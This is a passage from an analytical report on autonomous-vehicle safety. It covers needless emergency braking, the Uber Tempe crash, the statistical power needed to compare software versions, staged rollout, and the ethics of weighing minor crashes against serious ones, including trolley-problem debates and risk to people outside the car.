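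The investigation of Cruise, then a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, produced more data. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) counts 7,632 hard-braking events, including justified ones, and ten crashes to which Cruise's cars contributed. Four of these injured a vulnerable road user. Cruise said in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. It also said that some of this braking happened because the software had wrongly predicted the paths of vehicles or cyclists approaching quickly from behind. In those cases, the car braked to avoid a collision but made one more likely.

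Three other cases involve vehicles with human drivers:

- **Hyundai** recalled 421,078 vehicles in May 2026 because their emergency braking could react too early. Hyundai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) describes the software as "conservatively tuned".
- **Daimler** trucks braked for obstacles that apparently weren't there. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 trucks, and one of the crash reports involved a death.
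- **Tesla** drivers complained that their cars slowed suddenly on clear roads while cruise control or a more advanced driving system was on. NHTSA closed this investigation without a recall in June 2026, as NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) explains.

| Vehicles | What was counted | Number | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | All hard-braking events | 7,632 | 10 |
| Hyundai | Reports about the braking system | 376 | 4 |
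| Daimler | Reports of false braking | 347 | 24 |
| Tesla | Cars with reports of sudden slowing | 25,900 | 0 |

There was one crash for every 763 braking events at Cruise and one for every 14 reports of false braking at Daimler. These ratios aren't comparable, because Cruise's data included every braking event above a threshold, while drivers are more likely to report false braking if it causes a crash. Still, the figures show that a team can't estimate the number of crashes from the number of braking events without knowing how hard the vehicles braked and what was behind them.

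The Teslas typically lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed over one to three seconds, and their drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA concluded that the vehicles behind did not come close enough to cause a collision. A robotaxi has no driver to press the accelerator, so a similar fault could have worse results.

None of these documents identifies the training mix as a cause. Cruise's faults involved prediction and sensor precision at close range, and some of the complaints about Teslas coincided with the company's decision to stop using radar. Among Daimler trucks of the same models and years, one supplier's braking system had far fewer claims than another's. Too many emergencies in training can cause false alarms, as the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed, but so can a handwritten threshold or a poor sensor.

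### What happened when Uber suppressed false alarms

A team that finds needless braking might make the car wait before it brakes hard. Uber had done this in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or jerk above 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres.

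If the car could no longer avoid the crash after that second, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Uber relied on the human operator to step in, but she was streaming a television show on her phone that night.

The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 70 km/h, but delayed its response, and the car hit her at 63 km/h.

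The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. The car was about 22 metres away when the delay began, and would have needed nearly 27 metres to stop even if it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared. If it had started braking straight away but within its jerk limit of 5, the braking would have built up so slowly that the car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted later, the speed would have been about 37 km/h. Removing the delay would therefore have helped only a little unless the car was also allowed to brake more sharply.

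After the crash, Uber did both. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber told investigators that hard braking at false alarms had not increased. This is weak evidence, because Uber ran the new tests at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop and had also changed other parts of the software. One of those changes made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. When Uber replayed the crash in simulation, the new software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. Recognising a hazard earlier can reduce both crashes and needless hard braking, whereas delaying the response reduces needless braking but makes crashes more likely.

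Uber's earlier crash records would have given little warning of the fatal crash. From September 2016 until then, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car from behind in 25 of them and sideswiped it in 8. The test car struck something in only 2. The NTSB does not say how many of the rear-end crashes followed needless braking. Because most of the incidents were minor rear-end crashes, anyone who judged the cars by these totals could have concluded that they should brake less.

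### How many miles a comparison takes

Crash totals for current robotaxis are also hard to interpret. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin had been involved in 14 crashes, according to a 2026 report in The Next Web, which cites an estimate that this was about four times the human rate. Chance alone makes that ratio uncertain, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of 14 is about 8 to 23, which would put the ratio between about two and seven. The total also doesn't distinguish scrapes from serious injuries, or crashes in which the car was hit from behind from those it caused.

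Even a full breakdown of crashes by severity and type could not show the effect of a training mix. If rear-end crashes rise by 10 per cent in the month after an update, the new mix may be the cause, but the update may also have changed the braking limits, and the company may have moved into busier streets that month. To isolate the effect of the mix, the team has to randomly assign cars to two versions that differ only in their mix, and run both on the same streets in the same weeks.

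Such a comparison takes a lot of driving. If the current version has *N* minor crashes and the new one has 10 per cent more, the expected difference is 0.1*N*. The variance of a crash count is about equal to the count itself, so the standard error of the difference is √(*N* + 1.1*N*). A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise requires

0.1*N* = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(2.1*N*)

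which gives

*N* = 2.487² × 2.1 / 0.1² ≈ 1,300

The new version would then have about 1,430 crashes, so the average is about 1,360 per version. If the two versions average one minor crash per 100,000 miles, each has to drive 136 million miles. Larger increases are much easier to detect:

| Increase in minor crashes | Average crashes per version | Miles per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,360 | 136 million |
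| 20% | 370 | 37 million |
| 50% | 77 | 8 million |
| 100% | 28 | 3 million |

The number of miles needed also depends on what counts as a crash. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate of 3 crashes per million miles for human drivers in Michigan, based on five years of crash records. At that rate, detecting a 10 per cent rise would take about 450 million miles per version. A team that records every light contact needs fewer miles than one that relies on official reports.

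At one crash per 100,000 miles, comparing the two versions would take 272 million miles in total. Waymo had driven a little over 200 million fully autonomous miles when it published its lessons from them in 2026. The Next Web puts Waymo's fleet at 3,000 vehicles. If each drove 1,000 miles a week, the comparison would occupy the whole fleet for about 21 months, and both versions would probably be out of date before it ended.

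In a shorter trial, with 10 million miles per version, the team would miss a real 10 per cent rise about five times in six. As in simulation, finding no significant increase would not rule out a real one.

Hard braking gives an earlier sign because it happens more often. If each version brakes hard needlessly about once per 1,000 miles, detecting a 10 per cent rise takes only 1.36 million miles per version. The team has to separate needless from justified braking, perhaps by having people review a sample of recordings without knowing which version was driving.

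### Silent running and track tests

Before the new version controls a car in traffic, the team can run it silently while the current version drives. The new version receives the same sensor readings and plans its own path, but its plans don't reach the brakes or the steering. A program records each moment when only one version plans to brake hard, along with the speed and distance of the vehicle behind. The team can then estimate how often the driver behind would have had too little room to stop.

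Both versions face exactly the same traffic, which makes the comparison precise, but it holds only for a moment. If the new version would have slowed and the real car drives on, the recording no longer shows what the new version would have met next or how the driver behind would have reacted. Silent running can find false alarms, but it is poor at finding habits that develop over a whole drive, such as hesitating at one junction after another.

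On a test track, the car's own actions affect what happens, and engineers can repeat a dangerous situation with dummy vehicles. But a rare fault can be difficult to reproduce on demand. Hyundai began investigating complaints of unintended braking in January 2025 and first reproduced the fault that June, while monitoring its own fleet of cars. It later used test tracks to check prototypes of the corrected software.

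The University of Michigan's behavioural safety test combines simulation and track testing. Liu and colleagues designed it for outside examiners, who need no access to the car's software. They included ordinary traffic as well as hazards so that it would test basic skills too, and cite a study in which over 90 per cent of self-driving cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

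The first part, the Driver Licensing Test, has 14 scenarios, such as a vehicle cutting in or a pedestrian crossing the road. They cover types of situation that account for 71.5 per cent of crashes in comparable city driving. The researchers grade each case by how hard the car must brake or accelerate to avoid a collision, compared with what human drivers do. The car runs each case three times and fails the scenario if it collides even once. Autoware, an open-source driving system, passed 6 of the 14 scenarios in simulation.

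In the second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, the car drives laps of a simulated town with ordinary traffic and occasional dangerous moves by other vehicles. The test makes these moves more common and then corrects for this, as in the rare-event methods described earlier. Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware crashed an estimated three times per 1,000 miles, about a thousand times the human rate. The researchers also sorted the crashes by type and by the difference in speed at impact. The lowest speed group was 0 to 5 mph, so the test can count minor accidents separately.

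The laps revealed everyday faults too. Autoware stopped at a green light and blocked the traffic behind it because it predicted that a vehicle facing a red light would keep going. In a small roundabout, it got stuck after another vehicle edged in. The developers fixed the roundabout fault when they heard about it.

The test has some gaps for a team worried about overcaution. The licensing part leaves out cases that need little or no reaction from the car, where needless braking would be easiest to see. Its other vehicles keep a constant speed and don't respond to the car, and none of its 14 scenarios is specifically about a driver following too closely. The crash rate from the laps excludes runs in which the car got stuck. A car could therefore do well on both main scores and still drive awkwardly in traffic. A team could add harmless cases to the licensing part, such as a van that drifts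 slightly and returns, and count how often the car brakes hard.

The published results also cover only daytime city driving in good weather, with a speed limit of 30 mph. In simulation, Autoware received the exact positions of other road users instead of sensor readings, so the test could not reveal braking caused by a shadow or a plastic bag. The researchers also tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving software on the track. The car passed all ten cases, five in each of two scenarios, but the researchers meant to demonstrate the method rather than fully assess the car.

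### Staged release and rollback

A team that is satisfied with these tests can release the new version to a few cars first. Suppose 50 cars get the new version, 50 keep the old one, and each drives 1,000 miles a week. If cars with the old version brake hard needlessly once per 1,000 miles, that group will do so about 50 times a week. If the group with the new version does so 100 times, the difference is about four standard errors, and the team can detect the problem within a week. Crash counts would be almost useless over that period because the team should expect only about one minor crash every two weeks in each group.

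The same 50 cars would take about 27 weeks to reveal a 10 per cent rise in needless braking, while 1,000 cars on each version would take less than a week and a half. A small first stage can therefore catch large faults before they affect many people, and later stages can catch smaller ones. The cars should also meet the conditions in which the new version is most likely to fail. A first stage on quiet suburban streets, for example, will show little about how the new version handles motorcyclists who ride between lanes of slow traffic.

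As with the non-inferiority margins, the team should decide before each stage what result would make it go back to the old version. This could be a set increase in needless braking, or a single injury in a crash where the car had braked for no reason. Companies that own their fleets can act quickly. Zoox put a temporary measure in place the day after a motorcyclist ran into one of its braking cars in Las Vegas on 24 April 2024. Hyundai drivers, by contrast, have to take their cars to a dealer for the corrected software.

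Even a fast response may not be enough. On 28 April, another motorcyclist ran into a Zoox test car in San Francisco, and the corrected software did not reach all affected vehicles until November. Rolling back to an earlier version might not have helped, because the recall covered all software released before November. Rollback protects people only from faults that the new version introduced. A side effect of a new training mix would be such a fault, so rollback would work if the team had kept the previous version ready to use.

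## Deciding between a safer emergency response and smoother everyday driving

After testing, a team may have one version of the car that has fewer serious crashes and another that has fewer minor ones. A common way to choose between them is to add up the harm each is expected to cause.

### Adding up expected harm

The sum runs over every kind of situation the car meets:

expected harm = sum of (*f* × *p* × *s*)

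Here *f* is how often the situation occurs, *p* is the chance that it ends in a crash, and *s* is the average severity of those crashes, with a minor accident counting as 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that another vehicle cuts in sharply in front of a self-driving car once per 10,000 miles, that one cut-in in 2,000 ends in a crash, and that the average crash does as much harm as 40 minor bumps. Over 100 million miles, this gives 10,000 cut-ins and 5 crashes, which do as much harm as 200 bumps. The car also brakes needlessly once per 1,000 miles, and one time in 1,000 the driver behind bumps into it, which adds 100 bumps. If emergency training halves the crashes at cut-ins but doubles the needless braking, the total harm stays equal to 300 bumps.

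Training can change all three factors. In this example, it lowers *p* for cut-ins and raises *f* for needless braking, because how the car drives partly determines which situations it gets into. Training can also lower *s* alone. A car that brakes earlier may still hit the vehicle ahead, but at 20 km/h instead of 40 km/h, the impact has a quarter of the energy.

Now suppose that version A has 500 minor and 10 serious crashes per 100 million miles, while version B, which had more emergency training, has 560 and 8. If a serious crash counts for as much as *w* minor ones, the totals are

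A: 500 + 10*w*

B: 560 + 8*w*

B does less harm if a serious crash counts for more than 30 minor ones (2*w* > 60). The team doesn't have to agree on an exact weight, since someone who sets *w* at 100 and someone who sets it at 5,000 will both choose B. But they do have to agree on which crashes count as "serious", because 30 dented bumpers may seem about as bad as a broken wrist but far less bad than a death.

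The break-even weight is very sensitive to the rate of serious crashes, which is the figure the team knows least about:

| B's serious crashes per 100 million miles | B is better if a serious crash counts for more than |
|---|---|
| 6 | 15 minor ones |
| 7 | 20 |
| 8 | 30 |
| 9 | 60 |
| 9.5 | 120 |
| 10 | no weight is high enough |

If the rates came from driving each version for 100 million miles, the difference of two serious crashes would have a standard error of √(10 + 8), or about 4.2. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 10 fewer serious crashes for B to 6 more. A team with no prior view should put the chance that B really has fewer serious crashes at about 68 per cent. With a weight of 100, the chance that B does less harm overall is about 63 per cent. The team would have to drive each version about 2.8 billion miles, roughly 14 times what Waymo's fleet had covered by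 2026, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference this small.

Someone who wants only to minimise expected harm should still choose B at a weight of 100, because the formula uses only the average estimate of each rate, not its uncertainty. But the narrow odds are a good reason to run more simulations first and to check that nobody picked B because of a lucky test result.

Koopman and Widen (2024) give another reason for caution in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. Every car in a fleet has the same software, so one faulty update, or a power cut that disables traffic lights, could cause many severe crashes at once. A crash rate from normal months does not include such an event. In a set of slides, Koopman (2024) asks what a near-zero probability times a catastrophic consequence equals, which we can only guess at if the probability itself is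 a guess.

### When saving the most lives means leaving training out

Basl and Behrends consider designers with a simpler goal, to save as many lives as possible. Suppose these designers decide it is right in the trolley case to divert the trolley from five people towards one, because more people survive. It seems to follow that they should train a car to hit the smaller group whenever it has to hit someone.

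Basl and Behrends deny that this follows, because the training affects everything the car does. If training on unavoidable-harm scenarios causes more deaths in the rest of the car's driving than it prevents in those scenarios, the principle of saving the most lives requires the designers to leave it out. The car might then hit five people instead of one in a rare crash. The designers could regret this and still have applied the principle correctly. In their later chapter, Behrends and Basl trace the opposing view to a mistaken assumption about how engineers will build these cars.

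The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion holds only if the training really does cost more lives than it saves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in each unavoidable-harm scenario the car must hit either five people or one, and that everyone it hits dies. Without special training it hits the larger group half the time, and with training only 10 per cent of the time. The training then saves (0.5 − 0.1) × 4 = 1.6 lives per scenario. If the car causes 5 deaths per billion miles in all its other driving, the training is worthwhile unless it raises those deaths by more than the amount in the last column:

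| How often the scenario occurs | Lives saved per billion miles | Break-even rise in other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Once per billion miles | 1.6 | 32% |
| Once per 10 billion miles | 0.16 | 3.2% |
| Once per 100 billion miles | 0.016 | 0.32% |

The rarer the emergency, the smaller the side effect on everyday driving that would justify leaving the training out. This supports the programmer who wanted to ignore such accidents because they are rare. But it is almost impossible to check on the road whether the training has such a small side effect, because detecting a 3.2 per cent rise in deaths would take about 2.5 trillion miles of driving per version.

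The benefit could also be smaller than in the table because, as Hölzer (2025) notes in *Enter Technico*, current systems can't always detect how many people are in front of them. If the trained car still hits the larger group 40 per cent of the time because of miscounting, the training saves only 0.4 lives per scenario, and the break-even figures fall to a quarter of those in the table.

However, a small amount of such training might have no side effect. In the SafeFusion experiment, a small share of crash scenes barely affected ordinary driving, although those crashes were avoidable. If a small share of unavoidable-harm scenes turned out not to worsen ordinary driving either, Basl and Behrends's designers would have to include the training, by the same principle that led them to omit it. Designers can also choose something in between, such as the separate emergency controller described earlier.

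### What trolley cases can still contribute

Basl and Behrends do not think that trolley cases are useless, and Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, explains how designers might use them. He agrees that trolley cases can't supply crash instructions for a car that learns its behaviour, but he argues that this isn't their purpose. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes gases that don't exist but helps people understand real ones. Similarly, by simplifying a situation, a trolley case can show which features of an action matter morally.

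Keeling uses a formula much like the one for expected harm. The car should choose the action with the highest value of

sum over possible worlds of (probability of the world × moral value of the outcome)

Trolley cases can help settle what the moral value should include, though they can't help estimate the probabilities. In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could brake, letting him slide into the crowd and kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into him, killing him and saving them. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, even though more people would die. If he is right, it matters whether a car does harm or merely allows it.

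That distinction could change the choice between versions A and B. Suppose B's 60 extra bumps happen because it brakes for no reason, while the two serious crashes it prevents are ones that other drivers would have caused. A designer who counts harm done by the car three times as heavily as harm it fails to prevent would need a weight above 90, instead of 30, to prefer B.

Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, would distrust the intuition behind Keeling's example. Most people think it is wrong to push a heavy man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people, but permissible to pull a switch that drops him onto the track through a trapdoor. It is hard to see why that difference would matter morally, and after decades of work philosophers still have no widely accepted principle that explains such verdicts. Königs concludes that people's reactions to single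 cases of this kind are unreliable, and that those working on self-driving cars should start from more general judgements, such as that killing is worse than injuring and that people who travel by car must not shift risk onto cyclists and pedestrians. He also discusses the objection that people may have formed their general judgements from the same unreliable reactions.

Königs's advice is more practical for choosing between training mixes, because a designer comparing crash rates over millions of miles has no single case to react to but can ask whether a version shifts risk onto cyclists. The distinction between doing and allowing harm could also stand as a general judgement that doesn't rely on the motorcyclist case.

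LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to a different use of trolley cases, as tests that a car can pass. His main example is the Moral Machine, an online survey that collected nearly 40 million answers about whom a self-driving car should spare. A researcher could score a car by how often its choices match the majority's. LaCroix argues that such a score measures agreement with popular opinion, and that calling it ethical performance is a mistake. A dilemma has no agreed right answer, which is why philosophers find it useful. He accepts that a team might measure public acceptance, provided it says that this is what it is measuring.

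The same problem affects training. Designers who mark one action in each scene as desirable need a source for those labels, and survey answers depend heavily on the options offered. Hölzer describes a smaller survey by Bigman and Gray that let people choose to treat both sides equally. With that option, the share who preferred to save people of high social status fell from 79.7 to 12.7 per cent. By his reading of the survey's data, 81.6 per cent also chose equal treatment over saving the larger group, although a recent book reports the figures the other way round. Answers also depend on whether the car is the respondent's own. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, cites research in which people wanted other people's cars to minimise total harm and their own car to protect its passengers.

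### Making braking the default

Hölzer proposes to avoid most of these problems by making braking the default whenever a crash is imminent. He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral student. His main argument is that a car that swerves may encounter road users it has not detected, lose grip or roll over, and that it usually can't estimate these risks in time.

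UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, lets a car evade an imminent collision only if the manoeuvre is at least as safe for everyone as braking, does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's new path, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires the system to avoid and reduce harm, put human life first, and not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

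Koopman and Widen suggest a similar rule. Once a car predicts that it will probably hurt someone, it may try to reduce the harm but must not endanger anyone who was not already at risk. For example, it could not swerve away from a tree and run over a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They acknowledge that this may not minimise harm, but argue that there is no agreement on what the best outcome would be.

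A braking default has a clear advantage for the training mix because the team no longer needs scenes that teach the car which people to hit. This avoids any side effects those scenes might have, such as the swerving at bus stops imagined earlier. The team can use that share of the training for emergencies in which the car can avoid hitting anyone.

But braking can also cause harm. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that turned across the path of a speeding car, recognised the danger and stopped in the other car's lane, where the two collided. A braking default that applied too early would also increase rear-end crashes, and some crashes can be avoided only by steering into an empty lane. The team would still have to train and test the car's judgement of when a crash is imminent and when it is safe to steer. In an end-to-end car, the team would also need a separate program to enforce the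 default.

### Who gains and who loses

A version of the car can do less harm in total and still make some people worse off. Suppose that the serious crashes of versions A and B divide up like this:

| People seriously hurt, per 100 million miles | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Only people in cars | 6 | 3 |
| Pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |

Risk has shifted from the passengers to people outside cars. According to Koopman and Widen, a 2020 report for the European Commission recommends that no category of road user face more risk, even if total risk falls. They also quote a researcher who doubts that the public would accept a car that killed 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians.

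Such a rule is hard to apply when crash counts are small. A change from four crashes to five could easily be chance. If a team compares two equally safe versions across five groups of road users, there is about a 97 per cent chance that at least one group will appear worse off. The team therefore needs a margin for each group and evidence from more frequent events, such as how often each version brakes hard with a motorcyclist close behind.

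Minor accidents raise the same question. If B's 60 extra bumps come from needless braking, most involve drivers who happened to be behind the car. Unlike passengers, who can refuse to get in, these drivers did not agree to the risk. They also get no ride in return and may have to pay for the damage, because the driver behind is usually liable. For unavoidable crashes, the German government's ethics commission similarly ruled in 2017 that cars should not transfer harm to people who don't benefit from the automation.

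Lack of consent doesn't make every added risk unacceptable, because people don't individually consent to the risks human drivers impose either. But it strengthens the case for compensation. A company could pay for the damage whenever its car braked without reason, regardless of who was legally at fault. This would give the company a financial reason to reduce such braking. It would also cover repairs for people whose cars were damaged as a side effect of B's better emergency response, though money is a much poorer remedy for injuries.

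### Legal duties and public trust

Courts don't usually weigh lives saved against a life lost. As Koopman and Widen put it, saving 1,000 lives does not earn anyone "a coupon for one free homicide". If version B runs a red light and kills someone, its lower rate of serious crashes is not a defense to a charge of negligence. Regulators also order recalls over specific faults, regardless of a vehicle's overall record. Braking for no reason is a fault that regulators can identify, as the Zoox and Hyundai recalls showed.

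Legal fault is still a poor measure of harm. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that is never to blame when other drivers hit it from behind, but that they hit twice as often as they hit human-driven cars. They recommend separate comparisons with human drivers for at-fault crashes and for all crashes.

The pattern of harm can destroy public trust even when total harm is low. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman gives an extreme hypothetical in which self-driving cars cut annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He expects the public to reject those cars and thinks people would have good reason to.

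Public trust matters in practice because people who refuse to use a safer car get no benefit from it. The Moral Machine researchers defended their survey on these grounds. Nyholm reports that the philosopher John Harris replied that society should settle matters of life and death through careful legal and moral deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoons. A team that considers public reaction should therefore examine the reasons for it. People who are angry that the cars hit children more often are objecting to a real harm, while people who are angry about an unfamiliar kind of crash may not be.

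### Whether limits should come before trades

Koopman argues against using a single weighted score because, whatever the weights, good results on one group's concerns can outweigh bad results on another's. He proposes that designers first set a minimum standard for each concern, such as total harm, risk to vulnerable people and obedience to traffic law. A version that fails any standard is unacceptable, however well it does on the others. Designers may then optimise among the versions that pass.

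The non-inferiority margins that a team sets before training are limits of this kind. Suppose the team allows at most 10 per cent more minor crashes than version A has. It has also trained a version C, with fewer emergencies in its training mix than B. A serious crash counts as 100 minor ones.

| Version | Minor crashes | Serious crashes | Weighted total | Within the limit of 550 minor crashes? |
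|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 10 | 1,500 | Yes |
| B | 560 | 8 | 1,360 | No |
| C | 540 | 9 | 1,440 | Yes |

B has the lowest total, but the limit rules it out, so the team releases C. Compared with B, C has 20 fewer minor crashes but one additional serious crash. This is a bad trade by the team's own weights, and the person hurt in the additional serious crash could reasonably ask why avoiding minor crashes took priority.

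The best argument for the limit is that the team can measure minor crashes far more reliably than serious ones. If B brakes needlessly more often in simulations, track tests and a staged release, it is nearly certain to cause more minor crashes, while its advantage over C in serious crashes may come from an error in the simulator. A limit stops the team from accepting a known harm for a benefit that may not exist. That argument weakens as the evidence on serious crashes improves.

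It therefore makes sense to treat the limits differently. The team should meet any limit that protects people outside the car from serious injury, or that reflects a legal duty, before considering trade-offs. Exceeding a limit on minor damage should stop a release until someone has reviewed it, but the team should be able to raise that limit openly if strong evidence shows that this would prevent serious injuries. Often the better response is to retrain the car. If B's extra bumps come from braking too hard at false alarms, the team may be able to fix that and keep most of the benefit.

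Keeping the old version can also be unsafe. If A has a pattern of hitting cyclists, rejecting every new version for breaking some limit would leave cyclists at risk.

### What a decision record should state

In another set of slides, Koopman (2024) lists stating release criteria in advance, and then tracking the results, among the ways to increase trust. A team can do this with a written record, which should also note any later change to the limits or weights and the reason for it. For the choice above, the record might include these entries:

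| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Versions and training | A, B and C start from the same model; 2, 10 and 5 per cent emergencies |
| Unavoidable-harm scenes | None; we assume they would do more harm than good, and have not tested this |
| Serious crashes per 100 million miles | A 10, B 8, C 9; from simulation, and the order could be wrong |
| Minor crashes per 100 million miles | A 500, B 560, C 540; track tests also found more needless braking in B |
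| Weight and break-even | One serious crash counts as 100 minor ones; B beats A at any weight above 30 |
| Who gains and loses | Passengers gain; drivers behind lose; effect on motorcyclists unknown |
| Limit | At most 550 minor crashes; set before training |
| Decision | Release C, and retrain B to brake less at false alarms |
| Known cost | Perhaps one more serious crash per 100 million miles than with B |
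| Disagreement | One engineer would have raised the limit and released B |
| Reasons to reverse | Needless braking up by a fifth, or any injury after needless braking |

The entry on unavoidable-harm scenes matters because leaving those scenes out is also a decision, and it rests on a premise that the team may never be able to test on the road. A company will be most tempted to omit the entry on the known drawback, since a lawyer could quote it after a crash. But without that entry, reviewers can't tell whether the team noticed what it was giving up.

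The record should also list who set the weights and limits, and whether anyone represented people outside the car. If engineers and managers chose every number, other drivers and cyclists had no say in how much extra risk they would bear.
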